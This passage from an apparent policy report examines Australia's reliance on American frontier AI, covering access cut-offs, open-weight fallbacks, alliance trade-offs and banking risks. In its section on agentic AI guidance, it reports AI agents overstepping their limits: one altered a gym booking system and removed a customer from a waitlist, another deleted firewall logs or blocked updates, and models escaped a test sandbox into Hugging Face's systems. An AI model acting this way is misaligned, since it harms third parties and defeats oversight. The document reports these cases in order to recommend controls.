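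OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, and Australia joined it at about the same time. In April the company began briefing Five Eyes members to vet them for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI later announced Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries, which SiliconANGLE (2026) dates to the month before 22 June.

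Daybreak members do not all get the same model. According to Mitchell's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with patching tools & partners* (2026), most defenders start with the ordinary GPT-5.5 under the trusted-access rules, while OpenAI reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, for users under tighter controls. Other organisations get the technology only inside products from security companies such as CrowdStrike or Cisco. An Australian water utility could therefore benefit from Daybreak without an agreement with OpenAI, but its access would depend on the security company's contract. In September, OpenAI promised US$1 billion of subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

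An assessor should treat late Australian access to the most dangerous models as normal. A developer has good reason to start with a few dozen organisations it can supervise, and most of the companies that write the world's software are American. According to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, ASD and other Australian bodies negotiated their access. They may have to negotiate again for each new model.

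### Why a data centre in Australia does not settle control

Politicians often answer worries about dependence by pointing to the data centres going up in Australia. Local hosting does have real benefits, since sensitive data can stay in the country and a broken undersea cable need not stop the service. But the owner of the building may have no say over the cloud software or the model inside it. Three projects that Merchant describes show how this works:

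| Project | What is Australian | What American companies control |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret cloud, A$2 billion, due to operate in 2027 | The location, the security rules and the government's data | AWS runs the platform |
| GovAI, the AI platform for government agencies | The agencies and their data rules | AWS and Microsoft Azure supply the cloud |
| NEXTDC's A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI | NEXTDC, which owns the facility | OpenAI supplies the models, through Microsoft's cloud |

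American law can reach these services because it binds the parent company. If the US government ordered AWS to stop supplying a customer, AWS would have to pass the order on to its Australian business or break the law at home. The Australian business must obey Australian law and honour its contracts, which gives the Australian government grounds to resist. Merchant thinks these protections are real but sees no guarantee that Australia would win a conflict between the two legal systems.

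Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also use a warrant or court order to obtain data that a US provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Customers can protect their data from such an order by encrypting it with keys that only they hold, but encryption doesn't keep the service running if the provider withdraws.

The Top Secret cloud is the hardest of the three to replace, because Australia has no second platform at that classification. It would probably be harder to switch off suddenly than a public chatbot, since the machines will be in Australia and people with security clearances will work on them. A slower decline is easier to imagine, in which AWS could hold back software updates, spare parts or new AI models, and the platform would get less secure and less useful each month. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the Australian government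 can intervene at a data centre in a serious incident, but it can't make engineers in Seattle write security patches.

GovAI has two cloud suppliers, which should help if one has a technical fault but would not help against a US order to both.

### What Australian users could fall back on

The cheapest fallback is a second supplier. In June, a firm that lost Fable 5 could have moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. It would still have had to check that the replacement gave acceptable answers and met the firm's privacy and regulatory duties, so that work is best done before a cut-off.

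A second American supplier is much less useful as a backup when the US government causes the loss of access. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, another American developer released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, Mayer Brown reports. Customers looking for a replacement from the newest generation of models would have found both suppliers restricted.

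Open-weight models avoid this weakness once an Australian organisation has downloaded a copy. They are also more capable than one might expect of a fallback. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among those that reproduced Fable 5's findings in Anthropic's tests. The flaws in those tests were simple, however, so the result does not mean that Kimi could match Mythos 5 on hard problems.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Merchant considers China an unrealistic source for national security work and the most important commercial uses. An organisation that runs the weights on its own machines sends no data to China, but it would still have to test for hidden flaws or biased answers, and it can't be sure of finding them. Alternatives include Apertus, a Swiss model from 2025 that Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend as an example of open development. But outside users can't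 make a developer publish its next model, and governments may discourage publication as models become more dangerous.

An agency could instead persuade a frontier developer to install a closed model's weights on government premises. The copy would keep working if the developer cut the connection or withdrew the licence. But the agency would need a new transfer for every version, and the developer would have to trust the agency to protect the weights from theft, which limits the option to a few secure sites.

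All of these fallbacks need inference compute. If a US order covered cloud services as well as models, an open-weight model running on AWS would stop too. An organisation whose own machines can handle only a tenth of its usual requests would need to decide in advance which requests to prioritise.

### A worked cut-off

The open-weight lag is the time it takes the best open-weight models to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated it at about four months in May 2026. The following illustration, which is not a forecast, uses that figure to compare fallbacks.

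If the US government cut Australia off from every closed American model, an agency could switch to the best open-weight model, which would start four months behind the frontier. Or it could keep running a closed model already installed on its premises, which would have been the newest available on the day of the cut-off. The table shows how many months behind the frontier each option would be.

| Time since cut-off | Open-weight model, new releases continue | Open-weight model, new releases stop | Closed model on premises |
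|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 months | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 | 12 |

The installed copy of the closed model is better for the first four months, until open-weight models overtake it, provided developers keep publishing them. If the copy was already two months old at the cut-off, its advantage lasts only two more months. An agency that can afford both should therefore start with the closed model and prepare to switch to an open-weight one.

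The lag does not measure how long it takes to switch, and a fallback is useful in a short cut-off only if it is already running. If the agency needs six weeks to find hardware, install an open-weight model and test it, it has no AI service for those six weeks. In the June cut-off, it would have finished more than three weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, so it would have done better to wait.

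Whether a four-month lag matters depends on the task. An office that summarises letters would hardly notice it. Merchant argues that a lagging model is no substitute where rivals have better ones. This is convincing for cyber defence, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. The lag may also be longer for cyber skills. Anthropic's forecast implied that other developers would take 8 to 14 months from April to match Mythos Preview, although it covered developers in general, not only those that publish their weights.

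### Would Washington cut off an ally for long?

The usual counterargument is that American companies want Australian business. Frontier developers need foreign customers to pay for very expensive models, and hyperscalers have disclosed about US$16.5 billion of investment commitments in Australia, by Merchant's count. The US government also wants the world to use American AI, so it has reason to avoid driving allies to Chinese models. The Strategist suggested that the June order could backfire for that reason, and Tech Policy Press describes a conflict in US policy between controlling advanced models and spreading them. The order lasted only a short time, which is consistent with this argument.

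Commercial interest did not prevent the order in the first place, though. Anthropic said the recalled product had reached hundreds of millions of people. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, answered that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles", Information Age reported.

Americans also lost access in June, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could exclude only foreigners, and the government would face less pressure to end it. The return of Mythos 5 is a small example of such unequal access. American organisations had it back on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access for foreign partners.

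If computing power runs short, commercial interest could work against Australia, because a developer that can sell all its capacity in the United States loses little by making Australia wait.

A total cut-off lasting years still looks unlikely, since it would damage American companies and an alliance that Washington values. Australian organisations should plan instead for losing the newest models for about three weeks without notice, and for waiting about two months for restricted cyber tools. Most can manage that with an older model and a tested second supplier. Intelligence agencies and operators of essential services have more reason to pay for a fallback on machines they control, because for them even an unlikely cut-off could do serious damage.

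## Weighing what intelligence and defence alliances add and cost

The government that suspended Fable 5 in June also shares some of its most secret intelligence with Australia, so an assessor has to ask what Australia gets from its alliances that it couldn't get elsewhere, and what it gives up.

### What each arrangement does for AI

Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to share signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The five members divide the collection work and share the results. In Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*, Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, says they also compare targets and technologies to avoid duplicating work. AI is useful to them because they collect far more than people can read.

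AUKUS has two pillars. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines, and under Pillar II the three member countries develop other military technology together, including AI and autonomous machines. Pillar II gives Australia a share in these projects but no right to use a frontier model.

Since 1970, Australia and the United States have jointly run Pine Gap, a ground station near Alice Springs for American satellites. It collects signals intelligence and relays warnings of missile launches. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2017 describe how the station locates the sources of signals for American military operations. Neither government discloses what AI it uses there, though sorting intercepted signals is an obvious use. Australia's policy of "full knowledge and concurrence" means that ministers know what the station does and agree to its functions, but not that they approve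 each task.

The fourth arrangement is licence-free defence trade. In August 2024 the US State Department certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to those of the United States. From 1 September, approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States could exchange many military goods and technical data without a licence for each transfer. The Australian government estimated that more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed a licence would no longer need one. An engineer in Adelaide can now send a colleague in Texas the software for an autonomous vehicle if both employers have approval and the technology isn't on a list of exclusions.

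The certification did not help Australians who lost access to Fable 5, because it covers military exports under State Department rules. The June order came from the Commerce Department, which controls commercial technology. A close defence relationship therefore does not automatically protect an Australian bank's access to AI.

### What the AUKUS trials demonstrated

The partners held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to detect and track military vehicles. Engineers retrained the AI models while the drones were flying and moved models between the countries' machines. Retraining matters because a model that recognises one kind of tank may miss another, and an army that meets a new vehicle can't wait months for an update.

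Later that year, in South Australia, the partners tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack, including interference with satellite positioning. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced plans to use the same AI on the P-8A patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The software would process data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, so that one country's crew could use another's sensors.

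The trials are good evidence that the three countries can share models and data, but weak evidence that the models would choose the right targets in a war. The organisers picked the site and the vehicles, and the governments announced what the machines did but not how often they made mistakes. Even a low error rate can produce many wrong targets. If a model detected 95% of tanks and wrongly flagged only 1% of civilian trucks, then in an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks it would flag about 10 of each, so about half of the vehicles it identified as tanks would be trucks.

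### Shared warnings and joint operations

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned on 22 June that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. They urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also told defenders to use AI because attackers were already using it. Two of the six signatories worked for the US government, which was then barring Australians from Anthropic's newest model.

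The warning is only modest evidence of what membership adds, because Anthropic had made a similar forecast three weeks earlier and anyone can read a public statement. Members presumably benefit more from what they share in private, but outsiders can't measure that.

Joint operations are better evidence of what the alliances add. Powell reports that Bradshaw described a Five Eyes effort against cyber criminals, which led to one of the Australian Signals Directorate's longest and most complex offensive operations, run from Australia. Five Eyes membership seems to help less with access to commercial products, given Australia's wait for Mythos Preview.

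### What the agencies tell operators of AI agents

Five Eyes agencies also give technical advice. Their most detailed on AI is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from all five countries wrote together. It sets out five kinds of risk, each with an invented scenario:

| Risk | What goes wrong in the scenario | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
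| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's power to approve payments | Give each agent only the access its task needs, and make its credentials expire |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permissions from start-up after an attacker has compromised an add-on | Check permission at every request, and separate agents from one another |
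| Behaviour | An employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | Require a person to approve deletions and other high-impact actions |
| Structural | Agents pass false information to each other until the whole system fails | Allow only approved tools, and limit how much computing each agent can use |
| Accountability | Several agents make a wrong payment between them, and nobody can trace the error | Keep logs that agents can't alter, and make a named person responsible |

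The central advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Organisations should start small and give an agent more freedom as they learn how it behaves. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent may wrongly treat an action as not needing it.

In an Australian case in August, a customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The agent did what the customer wanted, but by a method the customer had never approved. The guidance calls this specification gaming and gives the example of an agent that blocks security updates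 because its goal is to keep a server running.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models, to look for the solution to the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with advice to restrict agents' permissions, monitor the agents continuously and be able to interrupt them. It noted that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards for the test.

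The guidance is sound but hard to follow in full. The agencies admit that AI agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, which are not low-risk settings, and that current methods can't reliably validate an agent's security. A small council won't have the staff to authenticate every agent cryptographically before each sensitive action. But it can remove an agent's access to payments and require a person to approve deletions, which would prevent much of the damage.

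The May advice to adopt agents slowly is in some tension with the June call to use AI in defence. An organisation can follow both by letting AI flag suspicious activity while a person decides whether to change the firewall. In separate advice for security teams, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that a badly designed defensive AI can give attackers a way in.

### What REDSPICE has built

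REDSPICE is a programme to enlarge the intelligence and cyber capabilities of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The government announced it in 2022 with A$9.9 billion over ten years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Signals Directorate’s implementation of REDSPICE*. ASD lists the programme's targets as tripling its offensive cyber capability, doubling its hunting for intruders in networks, and adding 1,900 jobs. The programme also promises advanced AI, which ASD needs to process growing volumes of data.

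The public can check very little of this. The "three times" claim has no published baseline, and the figure of 1,900 jobs measures how many people ASD wanted to hire rather than what they can do. The Strategist's *NDS 2026* (2026) notes that most claims of progress come from ASD itself. The Audit Office lists the programme only as a potential audit.

The Strategist also reports that the ten-year funding range for REDSPICE and related work rose from A$6.4–8.4 billion in 2024 to A$10–15 billion in 2026. It says the range "roughly doubled", but the midpoint rose by about 70%. Meanwhile, funding to harden Defence's own networks halved, although much of the software in its logistics and communications is old and hard to patch. If AI is making flaws in such software easier to find, that cut looks questionable.

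### Australian military AI policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* lists AI and autonomous systems among the changes that are making the world more dangerous. It also says AI has "the most significant potential for technological disruption in the coming years", as quoted in Harvey's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*. The department's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* names AI that helps commanders make decisions as a technology to bring into service quickly. EX2 reports that this strategy makes AI a priority in its own right for the first time.

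The Australian Department of Defence (2026) plans to spend A$12–15 billion on autonomous and uncrewed systems over the next decade, more than half of it on aerial ones. That is about 3% of the A$425 billion that the department's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) allocates to military capabilities, compared with 23% for undersea warfare. The 3% doesn't measure AI spending, because some uncrewed systems use little AI and much of the AI for intelligence is budgeted under other headings.

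The strategy has two aims that may conflict: forces that can work closely with allies, and self-reliance, which it defines as the ability to defend Australia "including when support from allies or partners may be limited". A submarine-detection model that American engineers maintain would help Australian forces work closely with American ones, but it would not meet the aim of self-reliance if only those engineers could update it when a new submarine appeared. An assessor can test any shared system by asking whether Australians could run and retrain it for six months without American help.

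Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to check whether each new weapon would break international law. The United States, Australia's main ally, never joined that treaty, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. The Australian Defence Force therefore can't rely on American approval of an AI weapon, and needs enough access to the system to do its own review.

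### What the alliances cost

Reliance on American systems is the most visible drawback of Australia's alliances. American companies supply Australia's F-35 fighters and P-8A patrol aircraft, and AWS will run its Top Secret cloud. These systems make it easier to work with US forces, but they need updates that Australia can't write itself.

Joint facilities could also make Australia a target. The strategist Desmond Ball argued in *A Suitable Piece of Real Estate* (1980) that the Soviet Union would attack American installations in Australia in a nuclear war. China would have a similar reason to attack Pine Gap, because its loss would weaken American warning of missile launches. But China would also have a strong reason to hold back, because the United States might interpret such an attack as the start of a nuclear war.

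A data centre becomes a more likely military target if armed forces come to depend on it, since the laws of war allow attacks on civilian buildings that make an effective contribution to military action. Australia could reduce the danger by keeping military computing out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. Defence is planning to buy counter-drone systems to protect critical infrastructure, but they won't stop a long-range missile or a cyber attack, and an attacker may well find a cyber attack easier.

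The alliances also put pressure on Australia to adopt military AI quickly, even if no American official asks it to. If American headquarters choose targets in five minutes and an Australian one takes an hour, Australia will either delay the joint operation or have no part in the decision. The United States Studies Centre recorded a view, expressed at a May 2025 meeting of 60 experts, that the United States had come to prioritise capability over safety. If Australia matched the American pace, it might have to accept less testing than it wanted.

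Washington can also use trade to discourage regulation. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. The threats did not stop Australia from announcing mandatory AI Standards in July 2026, but Parliament has yet to vote on them, and a minister who fears losing access to American chips may settle for weaker rules.

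Australia has already given up some freedom to work with China. To get the export certification, it criminalised sharing certain military and dual-use technology with many foreign citizens without a permit, even inside Australia. The law exempts citizens of about 25 countries, not including China. It also exempts fundamental research, so most university AI work can continue, but a laboratory that builds navigation software for military drones may have to turn away a Chinese colleague.

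### Testing the two fears

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes two risks that every ally has to balance. One is abandonment, where the partner fails to help when needed, and the other is entrapment, where the partner drags its ally into a conflict the ally would rather avoid. Moving closer to a partner usually reduces the risk of abandonment but increases the risk of entrapment.

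The June directive was a mild case of abandonment at most, since it covered every foreign country and lasted 18 days, and nothing public suggests that intelligence sharing stopped. Ukraine fared worse in March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence sharing with it for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. Australia's risk is probably lower because, unlike Ukraine, it has a defence treaty with Washington, but the episode shows that the United States can withhold intelligence as a bargaining tool without ending the relationship.

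Suppose that, during a dispute over China policy, Washington withdrew an AI model that sorted 100,000 intercepted messages a day and passed the 1,000 most important to ASD's analysts. The analysts could still read 1,000 messages a day, but without the sorting they would miss most of the important ones. ASD could avoid this by keeping an older model on its own machines, but there is no such fallback for the satellites.

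To see how the alliance could entrap Australia, suppose China blockades Taiwan and the United States goes to war. An AI system combines signals from Pine Gap with data from an Australian patrol aircraft and recommends a Chinese ship as a target. An American commander approves the strike within minutes. China could reasonably regard Australia as a participant before the Australian cabinet had met. The ANZUS treaty of 1951, the basis of the alliance, doesn't automatically oblige Australia to fight, but that is of little use if Australia has already shared the data.

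Intelligence from Pine Gap could help American forces strike a ship even before anyone used AI, but AI leaves Australia less time to object. Under the Five Eyes rule for AI agents, an operator decides in advance which of an agent's actions need approval. Australia and the United States could similarly agree which uses of Australian data need an Australian decision. American commanders would dislike a delay during a battle, so Australia would have to negotiate this in peacetime.

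Cyber operations may be more likely to lead to entrapment because they can begin in secret and before a war. The Strategist calls on Australia to show how it can combine its offensive cyber operations with its allies' without raising the risk of escalation.

Over the next few years, a short, partial abandonment by the United States looks more likely than entrapment, since Washington recently did something similar to Ukraine. Entrapment could do far more harm, however. Spare computing capacity helps with abandonment but not with entrapment, which depends on who controls the data.

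### How closely to integrate

Scale is a strong argument for closer integration. The United States spends about US$100 billion a year on intelligence, roughly 150 times the annual budget for REDSPICE at current exchange rates. Australia couldn't replace the satellites behind Pine Gap at a price it would be willing to pay. An analyst in The Strategist's *NDS 2026*, a collection of views from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the alliance indispensable for intelligence and technology, and argues that middle powers can't balance China without a great power on their side.

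There is also an economic argument. The United States Studies Centre's meeting record suggests that Australia could become a regional AI hub with close links to American technology. Microsoft helped pay for the meeting and would benefit from such a hub, so the numbers need checking, but the idea may still be right.

The best-known critics of the alliance doubt that the United States will stay in Asia. Hugh White, a former Defence official, argued in *How to Defend Australia* (2019) that the United States is unlikely to remain the region's leading power, so Australia must prepare to defend itself alone. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argued in *The Echidna Strategy* (2023) that distance protects Australia from China, and that hosting American forces able to strike China gives up some of that protection. Neither book is mainly about AI, but if White is right, any AI system that needs American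 updates will become a liability when Australia most needs it.

Australia can integrate more closely with its allies in some areas than in others, which weakens both cases. Shared warning has few drawbacks and is hard to replace, and even the Australia Roggeveen proposes would want early warning of an attack. Tougher terms are justified for AI used in weapons and targeting. John Harvey, a retired air marshal, thinks AI increases the need for sovereign capability and human judgement. Australia can have some of both within the alliance if it insists on a local copy of each model, the right to retrain it and the power to withhold its own data. If Washington refuses those terms for a particular system, the Australian Defence Force can still use it, but only for tasks it could do another way.

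## Testing the banks and the payments system

Most Australians keep their money at one of four banks: Commonwealth Bank (CBA), Westpac, NAB and ANZ. An assessor has to ask how much damage AI could do at one of them and whether a single failure could stop all four.

### What the four banks share

The table uses APRA data from Canstar's *Savings hit new record high, despite dip for CBA* and *Mortgage market hits a fresh high yet ANZ edges backwards*.

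| Bank | Household deposits, January 2026 | Home loans, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBA | 27% | 25% |
| Westpac | 21% | 21% |
| NAB | 14% | 14% |
| ANZ | 11% | 13% |
| All four, from dollar amounts | 72% | 73% |

ANZ's home-loan share excludes the loans it acquired with Suncorp Bank. The competition regulator tried to block that acquisition in 2023 because it feared the big banks would stop competing on rates, but a tribunal overruled the regulator, according to Your Mortgage's *The 10 biggest banks in Australia*. Macquarie, the fifth-largest home lender, has only 7% of the market, though its loan book grew by a quarter in 2025.

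A customer who switches from one of the four to another still depends on the same payment systems:

- The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) runs the settlement system through which banks pay what they owe each other.
- The New Payments Platform moves money between accounts in seconds, at any hour.
- Direct entry, an older system that works in batches, carries many wages and welfare payments.
- Visa, Mastercard and eftpos run the card networks.

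In October 2022 a fault in the Reserve Bank's systems delayed fast payments at many banks at once. The RBA's *Financial Stability Review* (March 2026) lists strengthening this shared infrastructure as a priority.

None of the banks publishes a full list of its technology suppliers, but their announcements show that they share some. All four have bought cloud services or AI assistants from Microsoft. CBA and NAB also use AWS heavily, and ANZ built its ANZ Plus app on Google's cloud. CBA has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as well. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses OpenAI models, so one bank's Copilot and another's ChatGPT may fail at the same time even though the banks pay different companies.

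Many of these suppliers are hard to reach because they are offshore. Recamara (2026) reports in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* that 80 of APRA's top 100 service providers are offshore, which presumably means suppliers to the firms APRA supervises.

### An AI-assisted intrusion at one bank

The following attack is invented, but it uses weaknesses that APRA has found in real firms.

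1. A software company publishes a fix for a flaw in a product the bank uses. The attacker's AI model compares the old and new versions and works out within hours how to exploit the flaw.
2. The bank takes nine days to test and install the fix, because a bad update could itself stop payments. The attacker gets in on the second day.
3. Inside, the attacker takes over an AI agent that handles customer refunds. The bank gave it broad permissions to save staff time.
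4. Those permissions lead to the system that prepares outgoing payments. The attacker tries to send money abroad and starts encrypting files.
5. The bank notices and disconnects itself from the payment systems. Its customers can't pay bills, and employers' wage payments don't go out.
6. When the bank reconnects, frightened customers move their savings to other banks within seconds.

Frontier AI matters most at the start of an attack. The RBA warned in October that frontier AI was reducing the cost and expertise needed for sophisticated attacks on financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026). The targeted bank has its best chance of stopping the attack at the third and fourth steps. A break-in need not lead to theft if a second person has to approve large payments and the agent can refund no more than A$200.

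The Reserve Bank can lend to a sound bank that is losing deposits, and the government guarantees deposits of up to A$250,000 per person at each bank. The guarantee protects savers if their bank fails, but it won't help someone whose card has stopped working at a supermarket. An intrusion at CBA would be a national emergency, but the payments system probably wouldn't collapse, because customers of the other three major banks could still pay each other as usual.

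### A failure at a shared supplier

Two accidents in 2024 illustrate what a supplier's mistake can do. Neither involved AI or an attacker.

UniSuper, a superannuation fund with more than 600,000 members, ran many of its systems on Google Cloud. Google staff had left one setting blank when they set up the fund's service, so the software gave the account a fixed term and deleted it when the term ended in May 2024. UniSuper had a duplicate under the same account, but the deletion removed that too. Members couldn't log in for about a week, though their money was safe. The fund recovered from separate backups, including some with another provider.

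On the afternoon of Friday 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. In Australia it disrupted banks, supermarket checkouts, airlines and broadcasters within the same hour. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. A bank that checked only its cloud contracts would have missed its dependence on CrowdStrike.

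If one AI model became unavailable, people could almost certainly still buy food. To approve a card payment, a bank checks the balance and runs a fraud check, and neither step needs a frontier model. That could change as banks use more AI for fraud detection. A bank whose fraud checks stopped would have to choose between approving payments unchecked and declining them.

A cloud or security-software failure that hit both banks and shops would be much worse. Card terminals can approve some small payments offline, and shops can take cash. But cash made up only about 13% of consumer payments in 2022, and cash machines would soon run out if everyone tried to withdraw money on the same afternoon.

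### Calculating the shared risk

If each of the four banks had a 2% chance of a major failure in any year, and their failures were independent, the chance of all four failing in the same year would be 0.02⁴, or about once in six million years. If all four instead relied on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing in any year, they would fail together about once a century.

In this example, moving to the supplier halves each bank's own risk, so all four boards could be right to approve the move. Before it, the country could expect eight separate bank failures a century. Afterwards it could expect four, but all in a single event, during which customers could not turn to another big bank.

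The percentages are invented, and the example ignores how long a failure lasts. A one-hour outage is an annoyance, but a one-week outage could leave people without food or wages. The example also counts failures that happen in the same year, although four independent failures would probably be months apart, while a supplier's failure hits everyone in the same hour.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because banks use similar software and face the same criminals. The RBA's *Financial Stability Review* (2025) refers to concurrent cyber attacks on Australian superannuation funds, in which criminals tried stolen passwords at several funds. Suppose some common cause would stop all four banks once in a thousand years even without the shared supplier. The supplier then makes a joint failure about ten times more likely, rather than tens of thousands of times.

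Fallbacks also change the result. If each bank had its own fallback that worked nine times out of ten, and the fallbacks failed independently, the supplier would bring down all four banks only about once in a million years. If they all relied on the same fallback, this would happen once in a thousand years. An assessor should therefore ask each bank which company provides its fallback and compare the answers.

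### The same error or the same trade

Shared models can also do damage when they are working normally. Suppose one bank's AI wrongly rejects a nurse's home-loan application because it misreads the way hospitals record overtime. She can apply to another bank, but if all four banks use the same model, they will all reject her for the same mistaken reason. Nobody may notice the error, because each bank sees the others reaching the same decision.

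In financial markets, the same problem could cause a sudden fall in prices:

1. Several superannuation funds use models trained on similar data.
2. A piece of bad news leads the models to recommend selling the same bonds on the same morning.
3. There are few buyers, so the price drops sharply.
4. The models treat the drop as further bad news and recommend selling more.
5. Funds that need cash withdraw deposits from the banks, which may have to sell bonds themselves.

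Brad Jones of the Reserve Bank warned of this herding in a speech covered by iTnews in *RBA warns AI, 'big tech' to weigh on Australia's financial system stability*. He noted that the models are complex and that their developers mostly fall outside financial regulation, so banks and supervisors may not see the weakness building up. Herding happened with simpler software in August 2007, when several American hedge funds that used similar computer models lost heavily within days as they all sold the same shares.

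There is still little evidence that AI would make herding worse. APRA found Australian firms using AI mostly for programming, insurance claims, loan applications, fraud detection and customer service, rather than trading. The link between super funds and banks is better established. In an APRA stress test, large and sudden withdrawals, including by super funds, put banks under considerable pressure, and a simulated halt in securities trading added to it, according to GRC Report's *Australian Financial Regulator Warns of Rising Pressures in New System Risk Outlook*. The banks managed to rebuild their reserves, but faster selling would give them less time to do so.

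### Fraud by imitation

A criminal can copy a voice from a short recording and use it to ask the speaker's relatives for money, or to pass a bank's voice check. In 2023 a Guardian Australia journalist used an AI copy of his own voice, along with his customer number, to get into his account at Centrelink, the welfare agency. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The others on the call were all fakes, and the employee sent the criminals about US$25 million.

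Australians reported scam losses of about A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, according to government figures. These totals cover every kind of scam, and many victims never report one, so they don't measure what AI contributed. But reported losses fell by about a third while voice copying became cheaper and better. Blocked scam calls, delays on suspicious payments and public warnings may have affected losses more than the new technology did, at least up to 2024.

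Banks can do more to stop scams without having to recognise a fake voice. Since 2025 they have been introducing a check that tells customers whether the name they typed matches the account they are about to pay. This would stop a scammer who claims to be a customer's daughter but gives a stranger's account. A bank can also call the customer back on a number it already has, and should not accept a voice alone as proof of identity.

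Fraud on this scale ruins some victims, but losses of about A$73 a person in 2024 don't threaten the banks themselves. Fraud needs cheap, widespread controls rather than the emergency planning that a shared outage requires.

### What APRA found in April 2026

On 30 April 2026 APRA (2026) wrote to every bank, insurer and superannuation trustee it regulates. The letter drew on a review in late 2025 of how selected large firms were adopting and controlling AI. All of these firms were adopting it, and many were already trialling or introducing it in important work.

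APRA found that firms were struggling to keep their security practices up to date. They had better tools for finding flaws but couldn't always fix flaws as quickly as they found them. They had not adapted their access controls to AI agents, and the speed of AI-assisted programming strained their checks on software before release. Some relied on policies telling staff not to use unapproved AI tools rather than blocking the tools.

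APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would replace a critical provider. Contracts often lacked terms on audits, changes to models or notice of incidents. AI built into other software was even harder to check, because a firm might not know whose model it was using. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management and relied too much on vendors' presentations.

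The letter uses words such as "some" and "few" instead of counts, so an outsider can't tell whether two firms or ten had no tested exit plan. The review also came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so it describes how prepared firms were for a weaker threat.

APRA threatened "stronger supervisory action" and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. It used such powers after criminals stole customer data from the health insurer Medibank in 2022, making the company hold an extra A$250 million in capital. But APRA said in April that it was not proposing additional requirements at that stage, so firms must meet its expectations under existing standards.

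### CPS 230 and CPS 234

Two of those standards matter most for AI. The first, CPS 234, has been in force since July 2019 and makes a firm's board ultimately responsible for information security. The firm must match its security to the threats it faces, classify its data and systems by importance, and test its controls. These duties still apply when a supplier manages the data. The firm must tell APRA within 72 hours about a serious security incident, and within 10 business days about a serious weakness that it can't fix promptly.

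CPS 230, which took effect on 1 July 2025, covers operational risk. A bank must identify its critical operations, such as payments, and set the longest interruption and greatest data loss it will tolerate for each. It must have a tested plan for staying within those limits. It must also manage its important suppliers and give APRA a register of them. If a disruption exceeds the limits, the bank must notify APRA within 24 hours. APRA is using supplier data to look for shared dependencies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA issues new report on financial system risks*.

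That register could solve the problem in the calculation above, since APRA can see that four banks have named the same supplier when each bank knows only its own. The register will omit a model built into another company's product unless the bank has traced it. The standards also bind the bank, not the supplier. The European Union lets financial supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly, and in 2025 it added the big three cloud companies to its list of those suppliers. In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act places separate duties on some data centres, but APRA mostly has to work through the banks' contracts.

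### How prepared the system is

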